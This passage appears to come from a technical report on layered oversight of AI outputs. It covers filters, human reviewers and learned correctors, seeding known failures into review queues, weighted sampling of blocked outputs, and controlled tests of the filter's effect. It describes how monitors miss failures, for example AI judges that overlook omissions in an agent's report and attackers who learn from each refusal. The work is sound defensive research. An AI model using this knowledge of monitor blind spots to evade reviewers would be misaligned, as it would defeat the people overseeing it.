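- The filter's version, so that they can tell whether a change in blocks came from the filter or from the model's outputs.
- The final label, including who or what assigned it and whether that reviewer had seen the mark.

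A blank label should mean "undetermined", not "safe". A held output shouldn't count as caught until a reviewer decides to stop it. For outputs that pass or skip review, recording the score, version and daily count takes little space and lets someone check that every output is accounted for.

Some customers' agreements will forbid storing the text of outputs the filter catches. The developer can still keep the filter's score, rule and version, much as Anthropic keeps classification scores for longer than conversations. These records are enough to notice a sudden rise in blocks, but not to find out whether the filter was right.

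## Supplying reviewers and correctors with enough failures

Developers can replace some of the failures that a filter hides by inserting known failures into the review queue, labelling a random sample of blocked outputs, or producing new failures in tests. Reviewers need to see failures often enough to keep looking for them, while learned correctors need labelled examples in roughly the right proportions, so a source that suits one may not suit the other.

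### Known failures in the review queue

Airports have used seeded failures for years. In *threat image projection*, software merges a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who flags the bag learns at once that the threat was not real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that the system shows screeners threats more often and gives them feedback that real bags almost never provide. It also identifies screeners who miss too many threats. At many airports under EU rules, a screener whose detection rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

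There is little public evidence on how much this improves detection. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system compared with airports that had not, and screeners found the work more engaging. But governments restrict the performance data, so outside researchers can't easily tell which settings work best. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, advises that short bursts of projected threats, spaced further apart, work as well as single ones. It also warns that projected threats may not yet look real enough to make screeners think threats are more common.

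### What has raised detection in experiments

In 2007 Wolfe's group tried a series of remedies for the low-prevalence effect, and most failed. Pairing observers did little, because when one missed a target the other tended to miss it too. Adding a common decoy target helped only when it belonged to the same category as the rare one. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports that people found a rare tool more often if another tool appeared frequently, but a water bottle in 44% of images didn't help them find a gun that appeared in 1%.

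Short bursts of frequent targets worked better. Wolfe's group had observers search 1,000 bags without feedback, 2% of which contained a threat. The group interrupted this search with ten blocks of 40 bags in which half contained a threat and observers received feedback after each answer. Observers were then no more likely to miss a threat in the ordinary bags than in the bursts. They also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell threats from harmless objects stayed about the same.

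Later attempts at other remedies had mixed results. Showing people which parts of an image they hadn't looked at didn't help. Asking them to pick the item most like the target removed the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare, but it also made people pick something in every image without a target. The tendency returned when researchers also asked whether the chosen item really was a target. Dividing the work is more promising. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* cites an experiment in which people missed fewer rare targets when each looked for a different type than when one person looked for all of them.

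Becker and colleagues tested whether scattered insertions work as well as bursts. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among 12 similar shapes. Each student completed one block of 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T, and another block with 50 extra displays that gave feedback. About half the students got the extra displays in one burst, and half of those displays contained a T. The others got *probe trials*, which always contained a T and appeared at random through the block.

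Both methods improved detection of the ordinary Ts by about the same amount. The effect was large by psychology's conventions (a partial eta squared of 0.25), and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Students also took about 8% longer to decide that a display was empty.

A second experiment, with 160 students, tested whether probes for one target help people catch another. Students looked for a T or an O, each of which appeared in 10% of ordinary displays. The researchers varied how many of the probes contained each letter. The table shows the change in the catch rate for a letter, divided by the standard deviation of that change across students.

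| Share of probes that contained the letter | Improvement in catching that letter |
|---|---|
| 0% | −0.16 (no reliable change) |
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0.82 |

Students who saw only T probes or only O probes got better at finding that letter but not the other. An eye-tracking experiment with 32 students suggests why. Probes raised the catch rate from 68% to 76%, but students examined about as many shapes in empty displays as before. They looked first at shapes resembling the letter that most probes contained, and the share of targets they never looked at fell from 17.8% to 12.5%.

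In the last experiment, 81 students received probes either with or without feedback. The catch rate for the frequently probed letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, and feedback did not reliably affect the improvement. Students in the feedback group did better overall, but that comparison includes the block without probes, where nobody received feedback, so the groups may have differed regardless of feedback. Becker and colleagues still recommend feedback, because without it, someone who misses a probe never learns that a target was there.

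These results support Mitroff's view that people adjust to how often each particular item appears. They also give a reason not to seed the review queue with outputs the filter has blocked. Blocked outputs are the most convenient supply because they are real and take no extra work to produce, but they are the kinds of failure the filter already stops. Seeding with them could train reviewers to look for failures that seldom reach them. Seeded failures should instead resemble failures that reviewers have caught behind the filter, past escapes, and severe failures produced in tests.

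### When inserted cases mostly add false alarms

Chen and Howe had hoped to recommend inserted cases for a clinical trial but decided against it. They compared inserted cases with the system in the Australian state of Victoria, where two radiologists read each mammogram and a third settles disagreements. In their alternative, one person read each image and spent the time saved on extra images that always contained a target. These *catch trials* came with feedback and raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. Chen and Howe told participants, mostly students, why the extra images were there.

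When the target was a letter hidden in visual noise, catch trials probably raised both detection and false alarms. There was only weak evidence that people had become better at telling targets from noise. In a second experiment, the target was a fuzzy disc that looked more like a tumour. Detection again probably rose, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and people didn't get better at telling targets from noise.

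The comparison was demanding because the catch trials had to make up for the loss of a second reader. If every reader and reviewer independently catches 80% of targets, double reading catches about 90%. With catch trials, the study counted a case as positive if the first reader and at least one of two reviewers called it positive, which would catch about 77%. The first reader would have to catch 93% of targets to match double reading. The study also had only seven pairs of initial readers, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

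Task difficulty explains much of the remaining disagreement between studies. Suppose seeding makes reviewers more willing to stop doubtful outputs, which raises their catch rate from 70% to 80%. In the earlier signal-detection model, with 9,800 safe outputs a day, this adds about 5 false alarms a day if failures are very easy to recognise (a d′ of 4) and about 890 if they are hard to recognise (a d′ of 1.5). In an experiment with easily recognised failures, greater willingness to stop outputs can therefore look like a pure improvement.

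Becker and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms were too rare in their experiments to separate the two, though the eye-tracking results suggest that students did search better. Bursts also improved discrimination among specialists reading cervical cancer tests and among the new airport screeners in Wolfe and colleagues' study. Chen and Howe propose that rarity had reduced discrimination in those tasks, so bursts could restore it, whereas in the 2007 baggage task rarity had only made people stricter.

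Seeding AI outputs with failures is therefore most attractive where reviewers can easily confirm a failure they notice, such as a password in a code change. Where the line between safe and dangerous is unclear, as with many answers about virology, seeding could mainly lead reviewers to stop more safe answers.

### Choosing the rate and the types

In the running example, seeding 120 failures a day would raise the failure rate in the queue from 0.8% back to 2%. A reviewer who spends 3.5 minutes on each output sees about 137 outputs in eight hours, including about one real failure. Seeding would add one or two seeded failures to those the reviewer sees.

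That is far less than the experiments used. Copying the 2007 bursts would add 40 reviews for every 100 real ones, or about 3,950 a day. Copying Becker's probes would add about 1,980 a day. If 120 seeded failures fully reversed the drop of four to seven percentage points estimated from the visual experiments, they would prevent three to six escapes a day.

Reading 120 more outputs takes about 16 hours at 8 minutes each. Seeding may add even more time by changing how reviewers check everything else. In Lijo's checking model, reviewers who act as if 2% of outputs were failures return to 8-minute checks, which prevent more escapes, but the added time outweighs the harm they prevent. Seeding can persuade reviewers to accept that tradeoff but can't improve it. Even then, missing a seeded failure has to matter to them, since a harmless test item does no damage when it gets through.

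A developer could start by restoring the failure rate reviewers saw before the filter was added, then raise it only if reviewers catch more real failures without stopping too many safe outputs. Chen and Howe note that the effect of a burst of failures wears off within a few dozen cases, so a training session on Monday morning will probably not help on Tuesday. Scattering the failures over time avoids this problem and makes them harder to anticipate.

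A review queue can contain enough failures overall but too few of the types that matter most. If 10 severe failures a day reach reviewers, adding about 90 seeded ones would raise the share of severe failures in the queue from 0.1% to 1%, the level above which players of the airport game found most items. But if severe failures come in ten forms that look nothing alike, each form might need about 90 seeded failures a day.

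Becker and colleagues doubt that airports could cover every kind of threat often enough. But they deliberately used letters with different shapes, and the 2007 bursts helped people find guns and knives that differed from the ones in the bursts. Reviewers who look for a meaning, such as instructions for stealing credentials, may also generalise across wordings. Developers can rotate examples within each type so that reviewers don't memorise them, while keeping every important type in the rotation, because reviewers may learn to stop expecting a type that is dropped for a month.

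Feedback should come straight after the decision and show where the failure was, especially if the reviewer missed it. Cox's results suggest that feedback on every case can confirm that targets are rare. Feedback that covers only seeded failures might have the opposite effect, because each message reminds reviewers that failures occur. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that false feedback can also work, but reviewers who discovered the deception would have good reason to distrust later messages.

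### Making seeded failures realistic and harmless

Reviewers who can recognise seeded failures may learn to look for signs of seeding instead of failures. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 projected threats from their own airport. The screeners judged that 24% had visible faults, such as a threat that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and that 26% showed an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found at least one of these problems in 34% of the threats.

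The figure was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for threats projected into bags. Screeners knew that every image contained a fictional threat, so the study doesn't show how often they would spot one at work. Subtle faults could also influence people who can't name them.

One remedy is to put more threats in bags, though Riz à Porta and colleagues advise keeping some in trays, since screeners might otherwise stop checking trays carefully. Another is to prepare complete images in advance and inspect them for faults, but this works only where screeners can't see that the image doesn't match the bag in front of them.

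Reviewers of AI outputs may be able to make the same comparison. If they can look up the user's account, a seeded failure needs a plausible history, a normal timestamp and a conversation that leads up to it. Developers should also insert safe outputs made in the same way. Otherwise, every output that looks slightly artificial will be a failure, and reviewers can score well without reading closely.

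A seeded failure must never reach a user or take effect, even if a reviewer approves it. The safest design gives it no route out of the review system:

- The system stores the list of seeded items where reviewers can't see it, and removes each item after the decision.
- A seeded agent command points to a system that doesn't exist, so that releasing it by mistake does nothing.
- If the system can't tell whether an item is seeded, it holds the item.
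- A reviewer's decision on a seeded item can't suspend a real account or trigger an outside report.
- At the end of the day, someone checks that the number of seeded items removed equals the number inserted.

For the most dangerous subjects, even the text is a hazard. Developers can put wrong or incomplete steps in a seeded answer about a pathogen, as long as a reviewer would still have to stop it. They also need to leave seeded items out of failure counts and keep them from entering a corrector's training data as real traffic.

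### Sampling the outputs the filter blocked

For a learned corrector, labelling every blocked output is best if there is time. When there isn't, developers can label a random sample and use weights to restore the original proportions.

The procedure must give every blocked output a known, nonzero chance of selection before anyone reads it. An output selected with probability p gets a weight of 1/p, so that it also represents similar outputs nobody read. In the running example, sampling 10% of the 120 blocked failures yields an average of 12 labelled cases a day, each with a weight of ten. Together they count as 120 failures, which, added to the 80 that passed the filter, restores the original total of 200. Blocked types make up 60% of this weighted total, compared with only 13% if the cases were unweighted.

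Sampling blocked outputs also reveals when the filter starts blocking safe ones. Suppose an update causes it to block 30 safe outputs a day. A 10% sample would include about three of them, and would miss all of them on only about 4% of days.

These estimates are right on average but can be far off on a given day. If K blocked outputs have some property and each enters the sample independently, the weighted estimate of K has

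variance = K(1 − p)/p

For example, if 30 of the blocked outputs each day use a particular jailbreak, the daily estimate from a 10% sample averages 30, with a standard deviation of about 16. Over 30 days, the estimated total averages 900, with a standard deviation of 90, so the relative error falls from 55% to 10%. Estimating rarer types takes even longer. If a type appears once a day among blocked outputs, the sample will miss it entirely in about 4% of months.

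Large weights also make training less stable, because one odd or mislabelled case counts ten times. The effective number of examples, a common measure of this effect, is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. The table assumes that developers also find and label all 80 failures that passed the filter, and that labelling a blocked output takes 15 minutes.

| Share of blocked failures sampled | Labelled a day | Hours of labelling | Weight of each | Effective number of failures, including the 80 that passed |
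|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 | 3 | 10 | 31 |
| 25% | 30 | 7.5 | 4 | 71 |
| 50% | 60 | 15 | 2 | 125 |
| 100% | 120 | 30 | 1 | 200 |

With a 10% sample, the weighted set of 92 failures provides only as much information about the full range as about 31 evenly weighted ones. This is fewer than the 80 that passed the filter, so a corrector that will only work behind a functioning filter may do better without the weights. The weights justify their added variance if the corrector must also work when the filter breaks, or if developers want to retrain the filter itself. Capping the weights is a compromise. A cap of three raises the effective number of failures to about 72, but lowers the blocked types' share of the weighted failures from 60% to 31%.

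Developers can also label some blocked outputs at a higher rate than others. They might sample half of those with scores close to the filter's threshold, giving each a weight of two, and 5% of those with scores far from it, giving each a weight of 20. Mistaken blocks are probably more common near the threshold, so this finds more of them for the same effort.

The people who label the sample can also bias it, because they may call doubtful outputs failures if they know that the filter blocked every output in the sample. Mixing in outputs that passed, without telling labelers which are which, reduces this risk. It also reduces reliance on the assumption that developers know all 80 failures that passed, since labelers may find some that reviewers missed. Finding them takes a lot of labeling, though, because a random sample of 500 passed outputs would contain only about four failures.

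### Letting a few blocked cases through

Some payment companies offer a precedent for going further: they let through a small random share of the card payments their fraud models would have blocked, and weight the results. When a payment is blocked, the company usually can't find out whether it was honest. If a fraudulent payment goes through, the cardholder will often dispute it within weeks.

Suppose a company lets through 5% of 1,000 payments it would have blocked, and 20 of those 50 turn out to be fraudulent. Each payment let through represents 20, so about 400 of the 1,000 were fraudulent and the company would have blocked about 600 legitimate ones. If the average payment is $50, this estimate costs the company about $1,000 in fraud. It can reduce the loss by excluding large payments, but then it learns nothing about those.

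This is reasonable for payments because the company can cap its loss on each one, and letting the payment through is often the only way to get the label. Usually neither condition holds for dangerous AI outputs. A released cyberattack may do damage that nobody can cap or reverse, and someone can judge a blocked answer by reading it, without sending it to anyone. In the running example, releasing 12 blocked failures a day would take about 250 hours at 21 hours each, even if none were severe, while labeling them would take 3 hours.

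Developers should therefore label dangerous outputs on a system that isn't connected to users or live tools. Releasing a few blocked outputs makes sense only for minor types of failure where developers need to know how the user reacts, such as whether a blunt answer was unwelcome.

### Failures from tests and simulations

Tests can supply failures that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. Developers run the model in an isolated setting, have people or other models attack it, and save and label the outputs. For an agent, they might put false credentials in a copy of a company's network and record what the agent does with them. Developers should leave the filter on when they want to learn what passes it, and turn it off when they want examples of everything the model can do wrong.

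Skilled testers need a lot of time to find failures. The biologists who attacked GPT-5 for OpenAI spent about 127 hours for each severe case they found. Generating variations of an attack with a model takes much less work, but rewordings of the same attack don't each expose a new kind of failure.

Test failures mislead mainly because nobody knows how often they would occur in real use. Inverse weighting can adjust for a random sample of blocked outputs, because the probability of selecting each one is known, but it can't adjust for attacks that testers invented. Scores from a corrector trained on many such attacks may greatly overstate the chance of failure in ordinary traffic. Developers can recalibrate the scores using labelled outputs from real use, and should evaluate the corrector on such outputs too.

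Artificial examples can also teach a corrector the wrong distinction, just as unrealistic threats can mislead screeners. If a model wrote all the simulated failures and real users prompted all the safe examples, the corrector may learn to tell them apart by writing style. To prevent this, developers can have the same model produce a safe version of each simulated failure with the same subject, length and tone. For example, they can pair a failure in which an agent deletes a customer's files with a safe version in which it deletes temporary files using a nearly identical command, so that the corrector has to learn what makes the deletion dangerous.

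## Testing the whole system with and without the filter

Developers can also test whether a filter helps the system as a whole by seeding the same failures into the work of reviewers behind the filter and reviewers without it, then comparing how many each group catches. Comparing the number of failures reviewers report before and after the filter is added isn't enough. In the running example, if the filter stops all the easy failures, reports fall from 160 a day to 46 if the reviewers don't change, and to 40 if they get worse by just enough to cancel the filter's benefit. That difference of six reports is within ordinary day-to-day variation.

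### The closest tests of deployed systems

It is hard to find a published test that measures reviewers' catch rate both with and without a deployed AI system's filter, though some developers may have run one privately. The closest match is a pair of experiments on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, that Grüning and Katsaros (2026) report in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*. Each experiment had 100,000 members, half of whom had a filter that hid offensive content while the other half saw everything.

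The 2022 filter acted only after a member had reported a comment, and it cut views of offensive comments by 12%. The filter in the later trial scored posts and comments as soon as members wrote them, and it cut views of offensive posts by 95%. Neither filter measurably changed how often members visited, how much they read or wrote, or how much offensive content they produced.

These trials show that a company can randomise a filter on live traffic and follow the results for months. Grüning and Katsaros didn't measure moderators' catch rate, so the trials don't show how the filter affected moderators. The filter also hid posts from only one group, and the other group could still see and report them, so moderators never worked only with posts the filter had let through.

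Wikipedia was tested this way by accident in the first half of 2011, when ClueBot NG, a program that undoes vandalism, stopped working four times, for days or weeks at a time. Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, found that bad edits took almost twice as long to undo during these outages, but that other editors and tools did eventually undo them. *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024) credits the variety of the remaining layers, which included other bots, people using fast editing tools and people working in an ordinary browser. An AI system with one team of reviewers has fewer layers left if its filter fails. Delay also matters more if an output takes effect at once, because a reviewer who catches a harmful command an hour late can't prevent the harm.

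Auditing a single layer is easier than testing the whole system. For example, *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) compares the decisions of AutoMod, a filter on the streaming site Twitch, with labels on the messages. Such an audit estimates the share of failures a filter stops, but not what people do with the failures it misses.

### Running the comparison

A full test has six steps.

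1. Fix the harms and their weights before collecting results. Developers should decide how much worse a severe escape is than a mild one, what a wrongly blocked output and an hour of review cost, and how late a catch can come before it counts as an escape. They should also write down which result would make them remove the filter.
2. Record how the system performs without the filter. The filter should run silently during this stage, saving a verdict on each output but blocking nothing and showing reviewers nothing. Developers can then measure how well reviewers do on the failures it would have let through.
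3. Assign reviewers at random to a filtered or an unfiltered queue, and split user accounts between the queues at random. A reviewer who worked on both queues would carry habits from one to the other. Each queue also needs its own copy of any learned corrector, which developers retrain only on what that queue produces.
4. Insert the same seeded failures into both queues, at a point after the filter, so that both groups of reviewers see all of them. These should resemble the failures that the filter lets through.
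5. Run the test long enough for habits to form and for developers to retrain the correctors several times. People can become complacent within an hour, but a corrector on a monthly schedule needs several months. Results from the last few weeks matter more than the average.
6. Audit the final outputs blind. People who did not do the original review should read a random sample from both queues, without knowing which queue an output came from. They should also read some of the outputs that the filter or the reviewers stopped, to count mistaken blocks.

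Reviewers in the filtered queue should know as much about the filter as they would in normal use, since their beliefs about it affect how much they check.

Splitting the reviewers into their two groups during the unfiltered stage is also worthwhile, because it shows how much the groups differ by chance. Kwon (2026) compared several arrangements of AI code reviewers in *We Fixed the Scorer First*. Two of them had identical prompts in the first round, yet one found the planted defect in 15 of 24 runs and the other in 20. A developer who had changed something between the two arrangements could easily have credited the change with the difference.

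The blind audit measures what matters most, but it needs a very large sample. Distinguishing 40 escapes a day from 28, out of about 10,000 daily outputs, would require auditing roughly 37,000 outputs from each queue. At 8 minutes per output, that would take about 4,900 hours per queue. Developers can reduce the number of audits needed by sampling high-scoring outputs more often and weighting the results, but they will still learn about the reviewers much faster from seeded failures.

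### When the filter has to stay on

Some failures are too harmful to release for the sake of a test. The filter can keep blocking these from reaching users in both queues while developers change only what reviewers see. In the unfiltered queue, reviewers still see the blocked outputs, with no sign that they were blocked. If a reviewer approves one, the system records that the output would have escaped but doesn't release it. Reviewers therefore see failures as often as they would without a filter.

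This version is less realistic in some ways. A user who gets no answer may rephrase the request, and an agent whose command the filter blocks won't take the steps that would have followed. People outside don't complain about outputs they never received, so reviewers get less feedback than they would without a filter. The arrangement also fails if reviewers can look up what the user actually got.

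The filtered queue is risky too, because its reviewers may start to miss severe failures that the filter doesn't recognise. Developers can put another check behind both queues, keep its verdicts from the reviewers, and count anything it stops as an escape. They should also agree in advance how many severe escapes would end the test early.

### Separating selection from behaviour

Because the filter runs silently on the unfiltered queue, developers can measure the reviewers' catch rate there on just those failures that the filter would have passed. That figure shows what unchanged reviewers would do behind the filter. In the earlier example where the filter takes the easy failures and reviewers also get worse, the measurements would be:

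| Failures | Queue | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| All failures | Unfiltered | 80% |
| Only those the filter would pass | Unfiltered | 57.5% |
| Those the filter did pass | Filtered | 45% |

The fall from the first row to the second is the selection effect, and the fall from the second to the third is the behaviour effect. Seeded failures give a second estimate of the behaviour effect that doesn't depend on finding every real failure. If the seeded failures show no change but the audit finds many more escapes than expected, the seeded failures may be too unlike the real ones.

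Developers can separate the two effects more precisely for a learned corrector because they can keep a copy from before the test. They run that copy and the retrained corrector on the same failures, and any difference in their results comes from retraining.

### How many seeded failures the test needs

In this example the break-even catch rate is 50%, so the test must at least be able to tell 57.5% from 50%. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two catch rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each queue needs about

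n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With rates of 57.5% and 50%, n is 7.84 × 0.494/0.0056, or about 690 seeded failures per queue. The number needed rises steeply as the difference between the two rates shrinks.

| Catch rates to tell apart | Seeded failures per queue |
|---|---|
| 80% and 65% | about 135 |
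| 57.5% and 45% | about 250 |
| 57.5% and 50% | about 690 |
| 80% and 75% | about 1,090 |
| 80% and 77.8% | about 5,300 |

The last row is the earlier case of a filter that stops 10% of failures ahead of reviewers who catch 80%, so the most worrying kind of filter is also the hardest to test.

Seeded failures make failures more common in both queues, which weakens the contrast the test is meant to study. Suppose each queue gets half the traffic. Without seeding, failures are about 2.5 times as common in the unfiltered queue as in the filtered one. Adding 690 seeded failures to each queue over 30 days would lower that ratio to about 1.9, with failure rates of 2.4% in the unfiltered queue and 1.3% in the filtered one. Spreading the same number over 90 days would lower the ratio only to about 2.2.

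The formula also assumes that every result is independent, which is rarely true when one reviewer judges many seeded failures. If differences between reviewers account for 5% of the variation in results and each reviewer judges m seeded failures, then n seeded failures are equivalent to n / (1 + 0.05(m − 1)) independent ones. With 20 reviewers in a queue, 690 seeded failures are equivalent to only about 260 independent ones, and adding more could not raise that above 400. With 60 reviewers, about 1,540 seeded failures would be enough to match 690 independent ones. Comparing each reviewer with their own earlier record also helps, because it removes lasting differences between people.

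Repeating the same few failures causes a similar problem. Kwon's study used eight cases and ran each one three times. Treating the 24 runs as independent gives a p-value of 0.017 for one arrangement's advantage over another. When Kwon treated the case as the unit, the p-value rose to 0.0625, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. Kwon estimates that the study needed 12 to 25 cases, and that more repeats would not have helped. Similarly, a developer who shows 69 seeded failures ten times each still has a sample of only 69 failures.

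A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that the filter is harmless. If reviewers behind the filter catch 53% of 690 independent seeded failures, the 95% interval runs from about 49% to 57%, so the true rate could be below break-even. It is safer to keep the filter only if the whole interval is above break-even.

### What planted-error studies reveal and miss

Several recent studies planted errors to test human and AI checkers, but none compared the same checkers with and without a filter. Their results bear on what a filter test should record.

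In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 experts rated 12 teaching videos, first alone and then with scores from an AI judge. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones and counted 26 of these as valid planted errors. On average, experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores. They noticed 29% of errors when the score was off by two points and 55% when it was off by four.

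Experts changed their own ratings only 21% of the time when the AI's score was wrong and 17% of the time when it was right. Dong and colleagues conclude that people can recognise a bad AI output without acting on it. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because experts whose ratings were already sound were right to keep them when the AI disagreed. Still, a reviewer can notice a failure without stopping it, for example by writing "this looks odd" and then approving the output, so a test should record both the comment and what happened to the output.

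AI checkers may be particularly poor at detecting omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built pairs of clinical notes that differed by one error and asked AI judges to score them against a transcript of the consultation. Across eight designs, judges scored the flawed note below the clean one 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 50% to 63% of the time when the error was a missing fact (guessing would give 50%).

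Asking the judge to look for anything missing did not make it a usable detector. It did better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked each against the note. One version of this method flagged 37% of the notes with omissions and 6% of clean notes. These judges had little room to reason before answering, and a model from another family did somewhat better with one of the original prompts, so the size of the weakness varies. But an agent's report that leaves out a deleted file could easily pass a blind audit by an AI model.

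People don't seem to have the same blind spot, although they miss many errors. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Biro and others in which physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. According to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, 20 primary care physicians checked 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. Medical Economics reports that all but one of the physicians "sent" at least one reply with an error. They missed these errors even though more than a fifth of the drafts contained them, a far higher rate than they would see behind a filter.

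A catch rate in such a study also depends on how hard the planted errors are to find. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The AI systems found his first set too easily, so he made harder ones, partly by deleting text. The best system then caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. Litvak doesn't know how closely his errors match those in real papers. He also didn't count false alarms, and the systems that caught more errors tended to make more comments.

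In a filter test, the difference between the two queues is therefore more trustworthy than either catch rate alone, because both groups face the same seeded failures. Developers should also compare how many safe outputs each group stops. Otherwise, reviewers who have only become more suspicious will seem better at spotting failures.

### When nothing turns up

If auditors find no failures in n independent outputs, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n (the rule of three). If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn), which drops to 5% when pn is about 3.

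An audit that finds no failures in 1,000 outputs therefore can't rule out a failure rate of 0.3%, or 30 escapes a day in the running example. To show that severe escapes are below two a day, auditors would have to read about 15,000 outputs without finding one. These limits assume that auditors recognise every failure they see. If they recognise only half, both limits double.

Kwon's study found no errors in 178 claims by its AI reviewers. Kwon quotes an upper limit of about 2.1% on the error rate, from a two-sided 95% interval (the rule of three gives 1.7%). Kwon does not treat 2.1% as a real limit, because the claims were not independent and the checking may have been incomplete.

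A dashboard with no reported escapes is weaker evidence than a clean audit, because reports may depend on somebody happening to notice a failure. Suppose 40 failures escape each day and each has a 1% chance of causing a complaint. About two days in three will pass without complaints, and on those days the dashboard will look the same as if nothing had escaped. Seeded failures can help distinguish these situations. If reviewers catch most of the seeded failures and auditors find few real ones, failures are probably rare. If reviewers miss the seeded failures too, the lack of reports is only weak evidence of safety.

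### Warning signs between tests

Most teams can run a full comparison only occasionally. Between comparisons, they can use changes in routine figures to decide when to look more closely, although each change could also have a harmless cause.

| Change | Reassuring explanation | Worrying explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers report fewer failures | The model or the filter has improved | Reviewers have stopped looking, or the reporting tool is broken | Catch rate on seeded failures, and whether reviewers are finishing the queue |
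| Reviews get shorter | The filter has removed the slow cases, or tools have improved | Reviewers are approving by habit | Time spent on outputs that turned out to be safe, alongside the seeded catch rate |
| The corrector raises fewer alerts | Fewer failures reach it | Retraining has made it worse, or its scores are out of date | How an older copy does on the same outputs |
| Blocks stay level while outside complaints rise | The system has more users, or complaining has become easier | New kinds of failure are getting past the filter | Complaints per 10,000 outputs, and the filter's verdict on the outputs people complained about |

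The last row deserves the quickest response. Complaints come from outside the layers, so they can reveal failures that the filter and the reviewers both miss. A steady block count doesn't rule out such failures, because a filter can keep stopping familiar ones while attackers use other methods.

A team can learn more from several figures together than from one alone. If reports fall by a third and review times don't change, the model may well have improved. If reports fall by a third but reviews also take half as long and reviewers catch fewer seeded failures, the team should suspect a behaviour effect and audit a sample straight away.

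### Attackers who adapt

Tests with seeded failures and ordinary traffic measure how the system handles a given mix of cases. An attacker can go outside that mix and keep changing a request until something works. When the filter blocks one version, the attacker also learns what to avoid in the next.

Even a very low miss rate may offer little protection against an attacker who can try many times. An audit that finds no failures in 1,000 outputs is compatible with a failure rate of 0.3%. If each attempt had a 0.3% chance of success, independently of the others, 1,000 attempts would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. A real attacker could succeed more often by learning from each refusal, or less often if the system detects the pattern and suspends the account.

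Developers therefore need a separate test in which skilled people attack the complete system, with as much access and feedback as a real attacker would have. They should test it with the filter on and with it off, using an isolated copy if the harm is severe. Different testers should work on each version so that they don't apply what they learned from one to the other. The tested system needs to include the human reviewers, since a person may easily spot a request that the filter misses.

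The useful measures are whether an attack succeeds and how much time and how many attempts each success takes. If testers need ten hours to succeed with the filter on and nine with it off, the filter does little to stop them, no matter how many failures it removes from ordinary traffic.
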